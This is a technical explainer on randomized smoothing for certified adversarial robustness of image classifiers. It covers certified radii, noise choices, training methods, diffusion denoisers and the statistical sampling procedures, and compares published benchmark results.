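A shift of length ‖δ‖ lowers Φ⁻¹ of A's share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of B's share by at most the same amount. The gap between the two values therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so A stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Using Φ⁻¹ gives a larger radius because it accounts for how fast the vote share can change at each value. The share can change fastest at p = 0.5, where its maximum slope is 0.40/σ, and more slowly as it approaches 0 or 1. For two classes with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a proof that assumed the steepest slope everywhere would give a radius of 0.50 instead of 0.64. It could never certify a radius above 1.25σ, even at a share of 1.

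The slope argument also covers scores that do not come from a vote between exclusive classes. Levine and colleagues used their version to protect saliency maps, which score each pixel by its importance to a network's answer. If two pixels have smoothed scores a > b, their order cannot change within a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)). From this they count how many of the K most important pixels must stay in the top K. On ImageNet, the bound was too weak to be useful for ordinary smoothed maps, but it became useful when they set the highest-scoring fraction of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging.

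### Why the earlier radii were smaller

For two classes with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the tight formula gives a radius of about 0.64. The earlier formulas give smaller radii, about 0.20 for that of Lecuyer and colleagues and 0.52 for that of Bai Li and colleagues. All three proofs compare the noisy copies of x with those of x + δ, but the earlier two use cruder measures of the difference.

Lecuyer and colleagues relied on a standard inequality from differential privacy. For suitable numbers β and γ, it guarantees that

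A's share at x ≤ e^β · (A's share at x + δ) + γ

and that the same holds for B with the two points exchanged. The inequality has to cover every possible set of points, with one pair β and γ and a general-purpose constant that no particular classifier attains. The Neyman-Pearson argument finds the exact loss for the one share that the defender has measured.

Bai Li and colleagues used Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two distributions are. For two Gaussian clouds a distance ‖δ‖ apart, the divergence of order α is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Applying f cannot increase it, because replacing a noisy image with its label discards information. If the divergence between the clouds is smaller than a change of winner would require, the prediction is safe. The bound is loose because it allows for all of the divergence surviving in the labels, which is generally impossible with only a few classes.

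Divergences can also give tight certificates, however. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, note that one family, the hockey-stick divergences, characterises the tight certificates. They use divergences because the Neyman-Pearson proof depends on a ratio of densities, which becomes hard to handle when the noise includes drawing random subsets of a training set.

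### Laplace and uniform noise for l1

An l2 certificate is also an l1 certificate of the same radius, because the l2 norm of a change never exceeds its l1 norm. Other noise distributions can give a larger l1 radius. Lecuyer and colleagues proved an l1 guarantee for Laplace noise, and Yang and colleagues (2020) later extended the tight analysis to a range of distributions and norms. For two classes, the guarantees for the two distributions most relevant to l1 have short proofs.

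Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|ε|/λ) in each coordinate, with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Shifting x by δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the l1 norm. B starts with a share of 1 − p_A, which can grow by at most that factor. It stays below one half as long as

‖δ‖₁ < λ · ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A)))

Uniform noise draws each coordinate evenly between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of 2λ. After a shift, the part of the old cube that lies outside the new one is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume. In the worst case f returned A on that whole part and returns B on the part the new cube gains. A therefore keeps its majority as long as

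‖δ‖₁ < 2λ · (p_A − 1/2)

To compare the formulas, let every distribution have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. This means λ = 0.354 for Laplace noise and λ = 0.866 for uniform noise. The certified l1 radii are:

| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 2.20 | 0.86 |

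Uniform noise gives the largest radius at moderate vote shares, but its radius can never exceed λ, because the noisy copies stay inside a bounded cube and the vote doesn't depend on how f behaves outside it. Laplace noise gives the largest radius when the vote is almost unanimous. The table compares only the formulas, and the same network will usually have different vote shares under the three kinds of noise.

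The worst-case argument also carries over to the random edge flips used for graphs.

### The dimension limit for l-infinity

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel, which is an l-infinity threat model. An l2 certificate also applies to these attacks, but with a smaller radius. If each of the d input values changes by at most r, the l2 length of the change is at most r√d, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of R/√d.

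For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, so an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of about 1/388 = 0.0026, or 0.66/255. For finite p above 2, the l2 radius is divided by the smaller factor d^(1/2 − 1/p) to give the lp radius.

A defender would need an l2 radius of about 12 to protect a photograph of this size against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, the limit used in the attacks on small images. Even with a vote share of 0.999, that radius requires σ ≈ 3.9, almost four times the full range from black to white, and that much noise would hide most of the picture.

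Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem if the noise is still independent across coordinates. Suppose each of the d coordinates gets independent noise from any one distribution with standard deviation σ. Let f return A if the sum of the coordinates is below a threshold.

The noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d and, by the central limit theorem, is close to Gaussian when d is large. An attacker who raises every coordinate by r raises the total by rd, which is r√d/σ standard deviations. A therefore loses its majority at about r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, the same distance as under Gaussian noise. No certificate based on the vote share can give a larger radius, because f might be this classifier.

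In principle, this argument might not apply to correlated noise, but for a family of generalised Gaussian distributions the best possible radius also shrinks at the Gaussian rate, up to a constant factor. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang et al., 2022) attributes formal proofs of the limit to separate 2020 papers by Yang et al., Blum et al., Kumar et al. and Hayes, and to a 2021 paper by Wu et al.

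The limit assumes that σ stays fixed as images grow, but Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can grow too. Doubling an image's width and height turns each pixel into four. A classifier can first average every 2 × 2 square, which halves the standard deviation of the noise. The defender can therefore double σ without changing the vote shares, which doubles the l2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the l-infinity radius stays the same.

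This construction shows that higher resolution need not make the guarantee worse, but it works by discarding the extra detail, and it cannot make the l-infinity radius larger than it was for the small image. According to Li and colleagues, certified l2 radii are in practice similar on datasets of very different image sizes, so the l-infinity radii shrink as images get larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many, so the same l2 radius gives an l-infinity radius seven times smaller.

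### Using more information than the vote share

Both the tightness theorem and the dimension limit depend on a worst-case classifier that the defender cannot rule out from the vote share alone. A defender who knows more about f may be able to rule it out and certify a larger radius.

Measuring the slope of the smoothed score as well as its value can give a larger radius. The half-space classifier has the steepest slope that its share permits, so a gentler measured slope rules it out. In the interval example, the slope at x = 0.31 is zero. Li and colleagues report that methods using the gradient in this way have improved results only marginally and need many samples. Other researchers have obtained larger radii by assuming a particular model structure, but their methods no longer treat the classifier as a black box.

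Li and colleagues' double sampling method also measures A's share under a second noise distribution. The certificate then only has to hold for classifiers that have both measured shares. The second distribution is typically the first restricted to noise vectors shorter than some length T. If A's share is much higher among these shorter vectors, f makes most of its errors far from x, whereas a half-space with the same overall share would also make errors closer to x.

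Li and colleagues prove that, for two classes, one extra distribution is enough to find the true radius if it covers exactly the region where f returns one of the classes. The measured share is then 0 or 1, which reveals the whole region. For a neural network, finding such a distribution would require already knowing the decision boundary.

The more practical theorem for double sampling assumes "concentration": f is right on essentially every noisy copy whose noise is shorter than T. A fixed fraction of Gaussian noise vectors are shorter than T. Under this assumption, the standard certificate gives an l2 radius that does not grow with d, while double sampling gives a radius of at least 0.02σ√d when d is large enough. At σ = 0.5 on a photograph with 150,528 numbers, this lower bound is about 3.9 in l2 and 0.01, or 2.55/255, in l-infinity. The l-infinity bound no longer depends on d.

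The theorem also requires a different kind of noise. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length, about σ√d. Li and colleagues use a generalised Gaussian whose vectors have the same average squared length but vary much more in length, so many noisy copies of the input land well inside the error-free ball.

A rough calculation shows how this produces a radius proportional to √d. For one distribution in the family, the squared length of the noise is exponentially distributed with mean σ²d, so about 63% of the noisy copies lie within σ√d of x. Suppose f returns A throughout this ball, and an attacker shifts x by σ√d/2. In high dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given shift, so their squared lengths add. After the shift, about 53% of the copies (1 − e^(−0.75)) still lie within the ball, and A keeps its majority.

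Taken literally, the concentration assumption is too strong for images. At σ = 0.5, the ball around a 224 × 224 photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a radius of about 194. Two such photographs are at most 388 apart, and real ones are closer, so the balls around a panda and a gibbon would overlap. In the overlap, f would have to return both labels. The exact condition can therefore hold for photographs of at most one class at this noise level.

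Li and colleagues report, from an empirical check, that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy the condition for a significant portion of inputs. Random noise almost never lands where the balls overlap, so such a check can support only an approximate version of the condition. Li and colleagues use numerical simulations to study what happens under more general conditions.

The certificates do not depend on concentration. The procedure estimates both vote shares, allows for sampling error, and solves an optimisation problem to find the largest radius they justify. If f makes errors close to x, the second share is lower, which makes the radius smaller. With 100,000 samples per image, Li and colleagues certified larger radii than the standard method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The growth that the theory predicts appeared when they used 200,000 to 800,000 samples.

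## Setting the noise and training the base classifier

The defender has to choose σ before training the base classifier f. By the two-class formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), certifying a radius R takes a vote share of at least Φ(R/σ):

| Radius to certify | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 3.0 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99.87% |

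More noise lowers the share that f needs. It also destroys detail in the image, which lowers the share that f gets.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all vote for A, a defender who accepts a failure probability of 0.001 can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 3.8 for σ = 1.0.

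The ImageNet results that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 show the trade-off:

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Standard accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The σ given for radius 2.0 appears to be a mistake, since σ = 0.50 cannot certify a radius above 1.9 with 100,000 noisy copies. The 19% probably belongs to σ = 1.00, which has a standard accuracy of 44%. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 increases the largest radius that can be certified about fourfold and lowers standard accuracy by 23 points.

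### Why a network trained on clean images votes badly

Cohen and colleagues point out that at these noise levels, the distributions of natural images and their noisy copies hardly overlap. A network trained only on clean images has no training examples like the noisy copies it classifies for the vote, so its answers on them are largely arbitrary.

The certificate remains valid for such a network but is of little use. If the votes are spread over many classes, the radius is tiny or the procedure abstains. If f gives nearly every noisy image the same wrong class, the procedure certifies that class with a large radius.

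The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise with the same σ to every training image. Let F_y(z) be the probability that the network gives the true class y on input z. Training then minimises

average over ε of −log F_y(x + ε)

By Jensen's inequality, this is never smaller than −log of the average of F_y(x + ε), so reducing it pushes up the averaged score of the true class. Lecuyer and colleagues trained their network this way, and Cohen and colleagues did the same. They suspected that training for certified accuracy directly would work better. (The same remedy carries over to graphs, where the network trains on graphs with randomly flipped edges.)

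### Training for the vote itself

Salman and colleagues attack the smoothed classifier during training, a method known as SmoothAdv. For each image, they search for the shift δ within a set l2 distance that most reduces the averaged score of the true class, and then train on that shifted image with noise added:

minimise over the weights: the maximum over δ of −log(average over ε of F_y(x + δ + ε))

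The search takes a lot of computation. If it takes T gradient steps and averages over m noisy copies, each training step needs about T × m extra passes through the network.

MACER, by Zhai and colleagues (2020), trains without the attack and directly increases the certified radius, which it computes from averaged scores. The loss adds a penalty for every correctly classified image whose radius is below a target, so training concentrates on images that don't yet meet the target.

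Consistency regularisation, by Jeong and Shin (2020), is the consistency training that Horváth and colleagues used in their ensembles. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss, where F̂(x) is the average of the network's predictions over noisy copies of the image:

λ · (average over ε of KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + ε))) + η · H(F̂(x))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far each prediction is from the average prediction. The entropy, H, measures how evenly the average prediction spreads over the classes. A network could make the first term zero by giving every class the same probability on every copy, but the entropy term discourages this. Two noisy copies per image are enough in practice. Sun and colleagues chose this method because it was the fastest of the competitive ones.

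Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, collected certified accuracies for all four methods with 100,000 noisy copies per image:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 83.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
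| SmoothAdv | 82.0% | 54.0% | 32.0% | 67.0% | 56.0% | 43.0% | 27.0% |
| MACER | 81.0% | 59.0% | 38.0% | 68.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 25.0% |
| Consistency | 77.8% | 58.1% | 37.8% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

The entries in a row come from different noise levels, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a row. On CIFAR-10, better training raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 10 to 16 points. On ImageNet, the gains are mostly 5 to 8 points.

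The SmoothAdv figures for CIFAR-10 are uncertain. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists 63.4% at radius 0.5, while Lei and colleagues list 54.0%. A likely reason for the difference is that Salman and colleagues also trained versions with extra data, which scored higher.

### Putting a denoiser in front

All these methods require training f on noisy images, which is impossible if the classifier is a remote service and takes a lot of compute if it is very large. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to apply smoothing without retraining the classifier. A separate network, the denoiser D, cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The existing proof of the certificate still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier, f(z) = classifier(D(z)).

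Denoisers trained with a "stability" loss, which rewards the denoiser when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one, worked better for voting than denoisers trained to minimise the squared difference from the clean image. Even so, in Lei and colleagues' comparison, denoised smoothing certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% for a network trained on noisy images.

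Diffusion models, which were already available, are much stronger denoisers. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it little by little. In training, it learns to predict the noise in images with known amounts of noise, so it can denoise at many levels. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model with an existing ImageNet classifier without retraining either. They certified 71% of images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

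### Matching σ to a diffusion step

A diffusion model does not expect an image with plain Gaussian noise added. At step t, it expects

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε has standard deviation 1 and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Dividing by √a_t leaves x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √((1 − a_t)/a_t). The defender picks the step where this equals σ, which means a_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

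Diffusion models usually represent pixel values from −1 to 1, while σ here is measured on a range from 0 to 1, so σ is doubled before finding the matching diffusion step. For example, σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 on the model's scale, and the matching step has a_t = 0.5.

The base classifier handles each copy as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Multiply the result by √a_t, about 0.71 in this example, to get x_t.
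3. Run the diffusion model once to get a prediction ε̂ of the noise.
4. Compute the denoised image, (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂)/√a_t, and classify it.

*Beyond Classification* (2025) applies the same pipeline to tasks other than classification.

A diffusion model normally removes noise over many steps rather than in a single prediction, but the time grows with the number of steps, and errors can build up along the way. Lei and colleagues tested DensePure, a method that denoises in several steps and can also take a vote over several denoised versions of each copy. With five versions per copy, it certified 64.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, against 61.0% for the single prediction, but 38.4% at radius 1.0, against 41.4%. It took 52 minutes per image instead of about 4.

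The single prediction's 61.0% is ten points below what Carlini and colleagues reported for the same approach. Lei and colleagues used a classifier with 81.35% accuracy on clean images and drew 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Sun and colleagues obtained 64.4% with a larger classifier at σ = 0.5. The result evidently depends a good deal on σ and on the classifier applied after the denoiser, so a new method can beat a rerun of the 2022 method without beating its published score.

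### What the denoiser gets wrong

Substituting the formula for x_t into step 4 shows how errors in the predicted noise reach the classifier:

denoised image = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

The error left after denoising is σ times the error in the predicted noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and denoised them. As σ grew, the denoised images moved further from the originals, both in l2 distance and on a measure of how different two images look.

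Some error is unavoidable because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. A model trained to minimise squared error approximates their average, which tends to be blurry. The classifier was trained on sharp photographs, so the blurry inputs differ from its training data, a mismatch called covariate shift.

Sometimes the denoised image no longer shows the original object. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) calls such images "hallucinated". To identify them, it makes several denoised copies of each training image and picks out those the classifier mislabels. This is unreliable at first, because an unadapted classifier also mislabels denoised images that still show the object.

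Carlini and colleagues had already found that it helps to fine-tune the classifier, continuing its training on correctly labelled images that have been noised and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues make the noise adversarial. They draw random noise, shift it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the resulting image. By default they shift the noise once, moving each value by 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the guarantee is unaffected.

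With 10,000 copies per image, they measured these certified accuracies:

| Classifier behind the denoiser | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.2% | 23.0% | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 57.0% | 42.8% | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial noise | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

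Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The adversarial step adds about 4 to 6 points there, and between 1 and 7 on ImageNet.

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so each image accounts for one percentage point of accuracy. The experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, give an idea of how much results vary between runs. One setting limits the change in each noise value to 0.1 and another sets no limit, but a single step of 0.1 cannot exceed that limit. The two settings are therefore identical as described, yet their certified accuracies differ by up to one percentage point.

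### Denoising and classifying in one network

Running a large diffusion model on every copy is slow, so Lei and colleagues train one network, which they call rRCM, to do both jobs. In a first stage without labels, the network receives two noisy versions of each image, made with the same random noise at neighbouring noise levels. It learns to give the two versions similar internal representations, and to give different images different ones. Neighbouring levels form a chain from pure noise back to the clean image, so the noisy versions end up with representations close to that of the clean image.

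In the second stage, they fine-tune the network on labelled noisy images with a consistency loss, separately for each σ. The same kind of network had trouble learning when they trained it with this loss alone.

The network certifies an ImageNet image in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the single-step diffusion denoiser. At radius 0.5, the network certifies 62.6% of images and the denoiser certifies 61.0%. At radius 2.0, the network certifies 27.0% and the denoiser 21.2%. A deeper version of the network does better.

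### Why σ cannot be chosen afresh for each input

Some images keep their class under heavy noise and others do not, but choosing σ separately for each input to get the largest radius makes the certificate unsound. Suppose this procedure picks σ = 0.5 at x and certifies class A up to a radius of 0.8. An attacker then shifts the image by 0.3, and the procedure picks σ = 0.25 at the new point. The certificate guarantees only that the vote with σ = 0.5 still returns A there, so the vote with σ = 0.25 may return B.

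The proof is hard to extend to a changing σ in high dimensions. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, nearly all noise vectors with σ = 0.5 have a length within 1 of 194, while those with σ = 0.51 have a length of about 198. The two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap even without any shift, so the vote under one σ gives almost no information about the vote under the other. According to Sun and colleagues, Súkeník and colleagues (2022) showed that, for this reason, proofs based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only a little.

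One earlier workaround stores a region around each test input and keeps σ constant inside it. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, object that each output then depends on previous outputs, which can spread errors and uses more and more memory. Their own method is for text, where smoothing deletes words at random and the certificate counts word edits. The deletion rate depends only on the length of the text. A few edits can change the length only slightly, so the proof can cover every possible length and its deletion rate.

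*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising to the input. It treats guided denoising as a long series of noisy operations and uses differential privacy to bound the total effect of a change to the input. The paper reports gains in both standard and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Certifying the choice of noise

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) certifies the chosen σ along with the class. Sun and colleagues use two smoothed classifiers in turn:

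1. The variance estimator chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It is itself a smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level of 1.0, so the ordinary theorem gives a radius R_σ within which its choice stays the same.
2. The second classifier smooths with the chosen σ and returns a class, with its own certified radius R_c.

The prediction holds within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Inside that distance σ does not change, so the second classifier behaves exactly like one with a fixed σ.

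Either certificate could be false, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability. This reduces the radius only slightly, for example from 0.8277 to 0.8267 when σ = 1.0 and the base classifier assigns 80% of 100,000 noisy copies to class A.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies. They convert the radii R_i into target probabilities proportional to exp(R_i). Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 14%, 71% and 14%, which strongly favour the middle level. Radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give nearly equal targets of 32%, 36% and 32%, because choosing the wrong level would barely change the radius. A consistency loss makes the estimator's choices more stable, and one round of fine-tuning adapts the classifier to the chosen noise levels.

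On CIFAR-10, certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1, about 60% longer. On ImageNet, labelling the training images with their best σ took the most computation, occupying 128 graphics cards for 42 hours.

The ImageNet results, with 10,000 copies per image, include Multiscale, the strongest earlier method with input-dependent noise:

| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
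|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, no fine-tuning | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, no fine-tuning | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 0.5 or 1.0 | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

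Sun and colleagues report advantages over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, Multiscale is 8.2 points ahead.

An unmodified classifier with fixed σ = 0.5, however, beats even the fine-tuned dual system at every listed radius up to 1.5. The dual system loses certified radius whenever the estimator picks a poor σ or R_σ is smaller than R_c. But it also certifies some images at radius 2.0, where fixed σ = 0.5 certifies none, and its standard accuracy is 18 points higher than that of fixed σ = 1.0.

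A shorter list of noise levels works better on CIFAR-10. Choosing between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 gave a standard accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 73.5% for a fixed σ of 0.5, but lowered certified accuracy by one point at radius 0.5 and 2.7 points at radius 1.0. With all three levels on the list, the dual system without fine-tuning had a certified accuracy 8 to 9 points lower than fixed σ = 0.5 at both radii.

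### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Among the recent methods discussed here, adversarial fine-tuning behind a diffusion denoiser has the highest certified accuracies at radii 0.5 and 1.0 on both benchmarks. The network of Lei and colleagues comes second, with a larger sampling budget and less outside help:

| Study and data | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Copies per image | Test images | Pre-training |
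|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, ImageNet | 74% | 64% | 40% | 10,000 | 100 | existing diffusion model and BEiT-v2 classifier |
| Lei and colleagues, ImageNet | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 100,000 | 500 | their own, on ImageNet |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.8% | 46.6% | – | 10,000 | 500 | existing diffusion model |
| Lei and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | 39.2% | – | 100,000 | 500 | their own |

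The result in the first row probably benefits from extra training data, because BEiT-v2 normally learns from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. ImageNet has only about 1.3 million training images. The sample is also small: a score of 74 out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 65% to 82%, so it does not show an improvement over the 71% that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022.

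On CIFAR-10, results have improved at the larger radii. At radius 0.5, the higher of the two SmoothAdv figures, 63.4%, is still slightly above the figures for both 2025 methods. At radius 1.0, SmoothAdv reaches 39.6% and adversarial fine-tuning reaches 46.6%.

A 2026 method does not change this ranking. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues) adds randomness inside the network and limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change. Its best ImageNet figures are 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1.0.

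Some of their other entries need explaining, such as the 29.7% at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.25, because a vote over 100,000 copies at that noise level cannot certify a radius above 0.95. Their second certificate, derived from the limit on amplification, has no such cap, but their results table does not state which certificate each entry uses.

### Choosing between training, fine-tuning and a denoiser

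A defender chooses the required radius first, because it determines σ. Cohen and colleagues got their best results with σ set to half the radius for radii of 0.5 and 1.0, so half the radius is a reasonable starting point. A defender who needs several radii can compare two or three fixed noise levels before considering input-dependent noise, which is more complex.

If the classifier's weights are inaccessible, a denoiser is the only option. It works well only if a diffusion model exists for the same kind of data. A model trained on everyday photographs may remove the details that matter in a medical scan. Denoising also slows certification. Lei and colleagues found that processing each noisy copy on ImageNet took about 29 times as long as with a network trained on noise.

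A defender who has both a diffusion model and access to the weights should fine-tune as well. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning took one hour on one graphics card for CIFAR-10, and 0.7 hours on eight cards for ImageNet with 2% of the training images. Adversarial noise is worth trying once ordinary fine-tuning works, since it needs only a few extra passes per training image.

Training from scratch makes sense when no suitable diffusion model exists, when the images are simple or the required radius is small, or when the defender has to certify many inputs quickly. On MNIST at radius 0.5, consistency training certified 98.0% of images, while the best denoising method in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison reached 94.6%. Consistency regularisation is a good first choice because it needs little computation. SmoothAdv or MACER may add a few points but need more. An ensemble of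 such networks can raise the vote share further, but certification time grows in proportion to the number of networks.

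## Estimating the votes by sampling

The radius formula depends on the vote share p_A, which the defender can only estimate by running f on a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues gave two sampling procedures. PREDICT returns the class that g assigns to an input, and CERTIFY returns the class and a radius. Both can abstain.

### PREDICT: testing whether the lead is chance

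PREDICT needs the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, the number of copies n and the failure probability alpha.

1. Run f on n noisy copies of x and count the votes for each class.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes, A and B, and their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly.
4. If that probability is at most alpha, return A. Otherwise abstain.

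Step 3 counts uneven splits in both directions because PREDICT picks the leader after seeing the votes, and if two classes were really tied, either could have received more votes. A theorem by Hung and Fithian (2019) shows that this test also works with many classes. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is therefore at most alpha.

With alpha = 0.001 and 100 votes divided between two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. The leading class needs about 55.3% of 1,000 votes, or 51.7% of 10,000. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

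The leading class doesn't need a majority, because the test uses only the votes for the top two classes. If A gets 40 of 100 votes and no other class gets more than 12, PREDICT returns A.

### CERTIFY: two batches and a lower bound

CERTIFY uses two separate batches of noisy copies.

1. Run f on a small first batch, usually 100 copies, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate, A.
2. Run f on a fresh second batch of n copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes k for A.
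3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from k, n and alpha.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch must use new samples because the lead of the class with the most votes in the first batch is probably due in part to chance. Reusing the first batch's votes would include that chance advantage in the bound.

The first batch can be small because a wrong candidate does little harm. A class that is not the true leader has a share of at most one half, so its bound exceeds one half with probability at most alpha. Wrong candidates are also rare when the true shares are 70% and 30%, since the weaker class then leads among 100 copies less than once in 10,000 runs.

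The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the share p at which k or more votes out of n would have a probability of exactly alpha:

P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) = alpha

The bound exceeds the true share only when the count is so high that, given the true share, a count at least that high has probability below alpha. The counts that lead to this error therefore have a combined probability of at most alpha.

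For example, suppose all 10 copies vote for A and alpha is 0.05. The bound is the value of p for which p¹⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.74. If only 9 of the 10 vote for A, the bound falls to 0.61.

Suppose σ = 0.5, alpha = 0.001 and n = 100,000. If 99,000 copies vote for A, the observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the radius is about 1.145. If the true share were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2%.

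Library functions often compute a two-sided interval and split the permitted error equally between its two ends. Cohen and colleagues therefore pass 2 × alpha to the function they use, so that the permitted error at the lower end is alpha.

CERTIFY treats all votes not for A as votes for a single rival, so it abstains in the example where A has 40% and nobody else has more than 12%. A defender can avoid this by using part of alpha for the lower bound on A and the rest for an upper bound on the runner-up. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. The average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.61, and how he divided alpha between the two bounds made no significant difference.

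### What alpha promises

For any single input, CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most alpha. This probability is taken only over the randomly sampled noise, so the bound holds even for an input that an attacker has chosen.

The guarantee applies to each image separately, not to the whole test set. With alpha = 0.001 and 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, but the chance of at least one could be as high as 39%. To be 99.9% sure that all 500 certificates are correct, the defender can set alpha to 0.001/500 = 0.000002. This lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to alpha.

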